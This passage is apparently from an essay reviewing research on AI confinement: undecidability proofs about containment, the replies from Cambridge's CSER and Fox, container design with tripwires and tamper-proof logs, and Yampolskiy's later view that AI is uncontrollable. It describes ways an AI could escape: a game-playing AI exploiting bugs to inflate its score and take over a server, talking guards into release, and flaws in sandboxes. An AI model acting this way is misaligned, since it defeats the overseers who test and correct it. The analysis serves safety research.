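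Alfonseca and colleagues also concede in the 2021 version that people make progress on other undecidable problems, such as verifying source code, by accepting approximate solutions. They conclude that containment can at best achieve an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". Because small risks add up over time, such an error rate is a bigger problem for permanent confinement than for the delay Yampolskiy hoped for.

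The proof also depends on programs that can run for any length of time. If the keepers always cut the power after a billion steps, anyone could find out whether a program halts within that limit by running it that long in isolation. Real computers also have finite memory, which makes their halting problem solvable in principle. This is little help in practice, since a single gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of eight billion possible states.

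Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the practical difficulty with "busy beavers", the tiny programs that leave the most marks on a blank tape before halting. When they wrote, mathematicians had identified the winners only for machines with up to four internal states. The record five-state machine ran for 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had managed to prove that about 40 others never halt. They reasoned that a superintelligence would be harder to analyse. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The proof came more than sixty years after the problem was invented, which shows how hard such analysis can be, but it also shows that people can sometimes settle particular cases of a problem that has no general solution.

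### The reply from Cambridge

The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) made the same point about particular cases after press reports presented the theorem as proof that complex AI can't be made safe. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the mathematics and traces its core to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. Rice showed that no general procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute, where "non-trivial" means that some programs have the property and others don't.

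But engineers only need to check the program they have written, not every possible program, and they can write it in a way that makes checking easier. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops, for example, is entirely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof.

CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence must run arbitrary programs. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, so an AI could outperform humans on all of them without running whatever code it came across. A person with pencil and enough paper could also carry out any program, yet we don't consider people unpredictable in principle.

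Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They observe that formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check software, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. An AI that helped with epidemics or climate change would need the state of the world as input. The dispute is therefore over whether a system can be restricted enough to verify and still general enough to be superintelligent, and neither side proves its answer.

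CSER is right about what the theorem rules out, but its reply is less reassuring about current AI. Engineers write the program that trains a neural network, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine what the network does, and nobody can read those numbers like ordinary code. CSER acknowledges that a program may be too complex to predict in practice. Fox agrees that people can choose what they build, but he warns that if AI systems remain inscrutable, they might as well have arrived from outer space.

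### Predicting harm and preventing leaks

Even a perfect harm-checker would solve a different problem from Yampolskiy's, because it would predict whether a program would harm people if it ran, while confinement controls what information the program can send out. A prison guard can check that a door is locked without predicting what the prisoner would do if he were free. One step of the proof relies on confinement, since the program inside HaltHarm is harmless only because it is "isolated from the external world".

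The 2021 version begins by supposing that people have contained a superintelligence perfectly and want to test whether they can safely let it out. The theorem implies that no test could give the right answer for every possible machine. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Yampolskiy's answer from the 2012 paper, that "an AI should never be let out of the confinement 'box' regardless of circumstances". Read this way, their theorem supports his advice but doesn't show that confinement will fail.

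Predicting harm still matters to the confinement authority, because people will act on the AI's answers. Nobody can foresee everything a superintelligence might write in an essay, or what readers would do in response. If the AI can give only two answers, the authority can consider the consequences of both before asking the question. It may misjudge those consequences, but Turing's result doesn't prevent it from considering two cases.

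To examine the problem of leaks, Fox divides the traits a program can have into two kinds. A semantic trait depends only on which outputs the program gives for which inputs, such as whether it squares every number it receives. A syntactic trait also depends on how the program works, such as whether it has exactly ten internal states, which anyone can check by counting. Fox proves a version of Rice's theorem for traits, showing that no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial semantic trait.

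Fox suspects that containment is syntactic, meaning that two programs with the same output can differ in whether they are contained. Suppose we alter a harmless program so that it writes a secret in its working memory, erases it, and then continues as before. Its output is unchanged, but anyone watching the memory learns the secret. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't settle whether a procedure could tell contained programs from leaky ones, and Fox considers the question open. He accepts that the theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues holds under their own definition of containment, which considers only the program's output.

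An open question gives little reason for hope, however, because many syntactic traits are also undecidable. Fox gives the example of both having a certain number of states and halting on every input. He also proves that adding a finite number of programs to a non-trivial semantic trait can't make it decidable.

Fox expects containment to be undecidable too, partly because people playing confined AIs have talked their guards into releasing them. That seems irrelevant to whether a checking procedure exists. A better reason is that a small change makes HaltHarm apply to leaks. If it prints a secret instead of harming people, it leaks if and only if the program it runs halts, provided that running that program leaks nothing. Fox doesn't define a leak precisely enough to turn this into a proof, but a perfect leak-checker seems about as unlikely as a perfect harm-checker.

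Confinement doesn't require the keepers to verify the AI. They can try to verify the prison instead, which they design themselves and can keep simple. CSER mentions that researchers have already proved that an operating system was implemented correctly. Such a proof would still miss any channel left out of its model, so the remaining difficulty is mostly an engineering one.

### Containers for testing

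Yampolskiy worked on the engineering side of confinement with James Babcock, then at Cornell University, and János Kramár, then at the University of Montreal. *The AGI Containment Problem* shifts the focus from superintelligence to the first AIs of roughly human ability. Developers will need to test such a system before they trust it, but testing may be dangerous if the system can interfere with the test.

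Their example is an AI that tries to maximize its score in a Super Mario game. Human players have found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game, and an AI could use one to set its score to 2,147,483,647, the largest number the game can store. If the software that reports the score can handle larger numbers, the AI has a reason to break out of the game and look for flaws in the software that runs the game. It might eventually take control of the server. The AI could do all this without being superintelligent or wanting freedom, so the example gives developers a reason to use containers well before they face the kind of superintelligent AI Yampolskiy described in 2012.

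A container for testing an AI must do more than keep information in, and disconnecting the computer from the internet meets none of the additional requirements. Developers must be able to trust what they observe, so the AI must not be able to alter the log files. They also need to repeat a test exactly and restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards. The container should include tripwires, automatic checks that shut the AI down if it does something suspicious, and the AI must not be able to inspect or remove them.

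In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy agree with critics that containment is "not a long-term solution for AI safety". They see it as a tool for developing AIs that learn human values and help their makers find and correct mistakes. An AI that reliably did both would not need a container. Their view gives the extra time Yampolskiy had hoped to gain a more definite purpose, which is to test possible replacements for confinement.

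The AI needs information about people to learn their values, but it could use the same information to manipulate them. Babcock and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and suspect it will make hiding information less useful. They are more confident about restricting communication, and credit Yampolskiy with ways to stop even a superintelligence from tricking an operator into doing something dangerous. That claim is too strong, because a false "yes" could do this if the operator asked whether a reactor was safe.

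Competition between developers is another difficulty. Babcock and colleagues classify yes/no answers and fully encrypted AIs as "heavy" containment, which they expect competing developers to reject because it would make them fall behind. "Light" containment includes ordinary virtual machines and firewalls. "Medium" containment is somewhat more burdensome and includes, for instance, preventing the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. Developers are most likely to accept the light measures, but a superintelligence would also be most likely to defeat them. When Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of software flaws, they found that critical vulnerabilities had been discovered in the previous two years in every major virtualization and sandboxing product they looked at.

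They recommend combining several kinds of container, with tripwires to catch an AI that has broken through one but not yet the next. This should work well if the layers have unrelated flaws, but much less well if the AI found a flaw in the processor that all of them depend on. Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025), in *GUILLOTINE*, propose purpose-built hardware and software for isolating dangerous AI models, and refer readers to Yampolskiy's confinement paper for an overview of earlier work.

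### Yampolskiy's change of mind

In 2012 Yampolskiy hoped that confinement would give researchers time to find a permanent solution. By 2020, when he called powerful AI uncontainable, he had concluded that no permanent solution existed. *On Controllability of AI* asks how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". This question is broader than confinement because it also covers attempts to give an AI harmless goals.

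His opinion of confinement itself had changed less. He wrote that methods of limiting what a superintelligence can do were generally agreed to be "at best temporary safety measures", which is close to what he thought in 2012. He had changed his mind more about what would come after confinement. He and Joshua Fox had once recommended building systems with human-friendly values, but he now argued that no method could make an advanced AI fully controllable.

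Yampolskiy's argument rests partly on the burden of proof. Computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before investing in it, he writes, yet he knew of no proof or rigorous argument that people could control a superintelligence. This is a reasonable complaint, but the lack of a proof that control is possible doesn't show that it's impossible. He quotes Yudkowsky's warning that a claim of impossibility covers every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. He also writes that we don't currently know the status of the control problem "with any degree of confidence", which is hard to reconcile with his announcement that he will show it to be unsolvable.

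Yampolskiy's conclusion depends largely on what he would accept as a solution. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a method that controlled it should also work on easier systems. He accepts that people can fully control a program that plays noughts and crosses, and that they can make advanced AI safer. But he denies that they can make it completely safe, and he holds that partial safety doesn't exist where humanity's survival is at stake.

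That standard seems too strict for comparing policies, since a 1 per cent risk of extinction is much better than a 50 per cent risk. A temporary prison doesn't have to meet it either, but the standard makes more sense for a system that people would have to control forever, because even a small yearly risk would eventually add up to near certainty.

If Yampolskiy's later view is correct, however, his original reason for confining a superintelligence is much weaker. The time gained by confinement is valuable if researchers can use it to find a lasting solution. If no solution exists, people could gain the same time more safely by not building the superintelligence. Confinement would then be useful mainly for the answers the AI gave in the meantime, or as a precaution in case somebody built one anyway.
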